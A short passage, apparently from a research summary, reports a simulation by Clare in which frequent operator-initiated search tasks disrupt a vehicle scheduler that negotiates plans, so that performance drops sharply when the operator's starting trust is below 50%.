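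Some systems are more sensitive to operator interference. When vehicles negotiate a plan among themselves, they may need time to agree before the operator changes anything. Clare simulated such a scheduler by making frequent search tasks harmful. Performance then dropped sharply when starting trust was below 50%, which includes most of the range that had worked best before.
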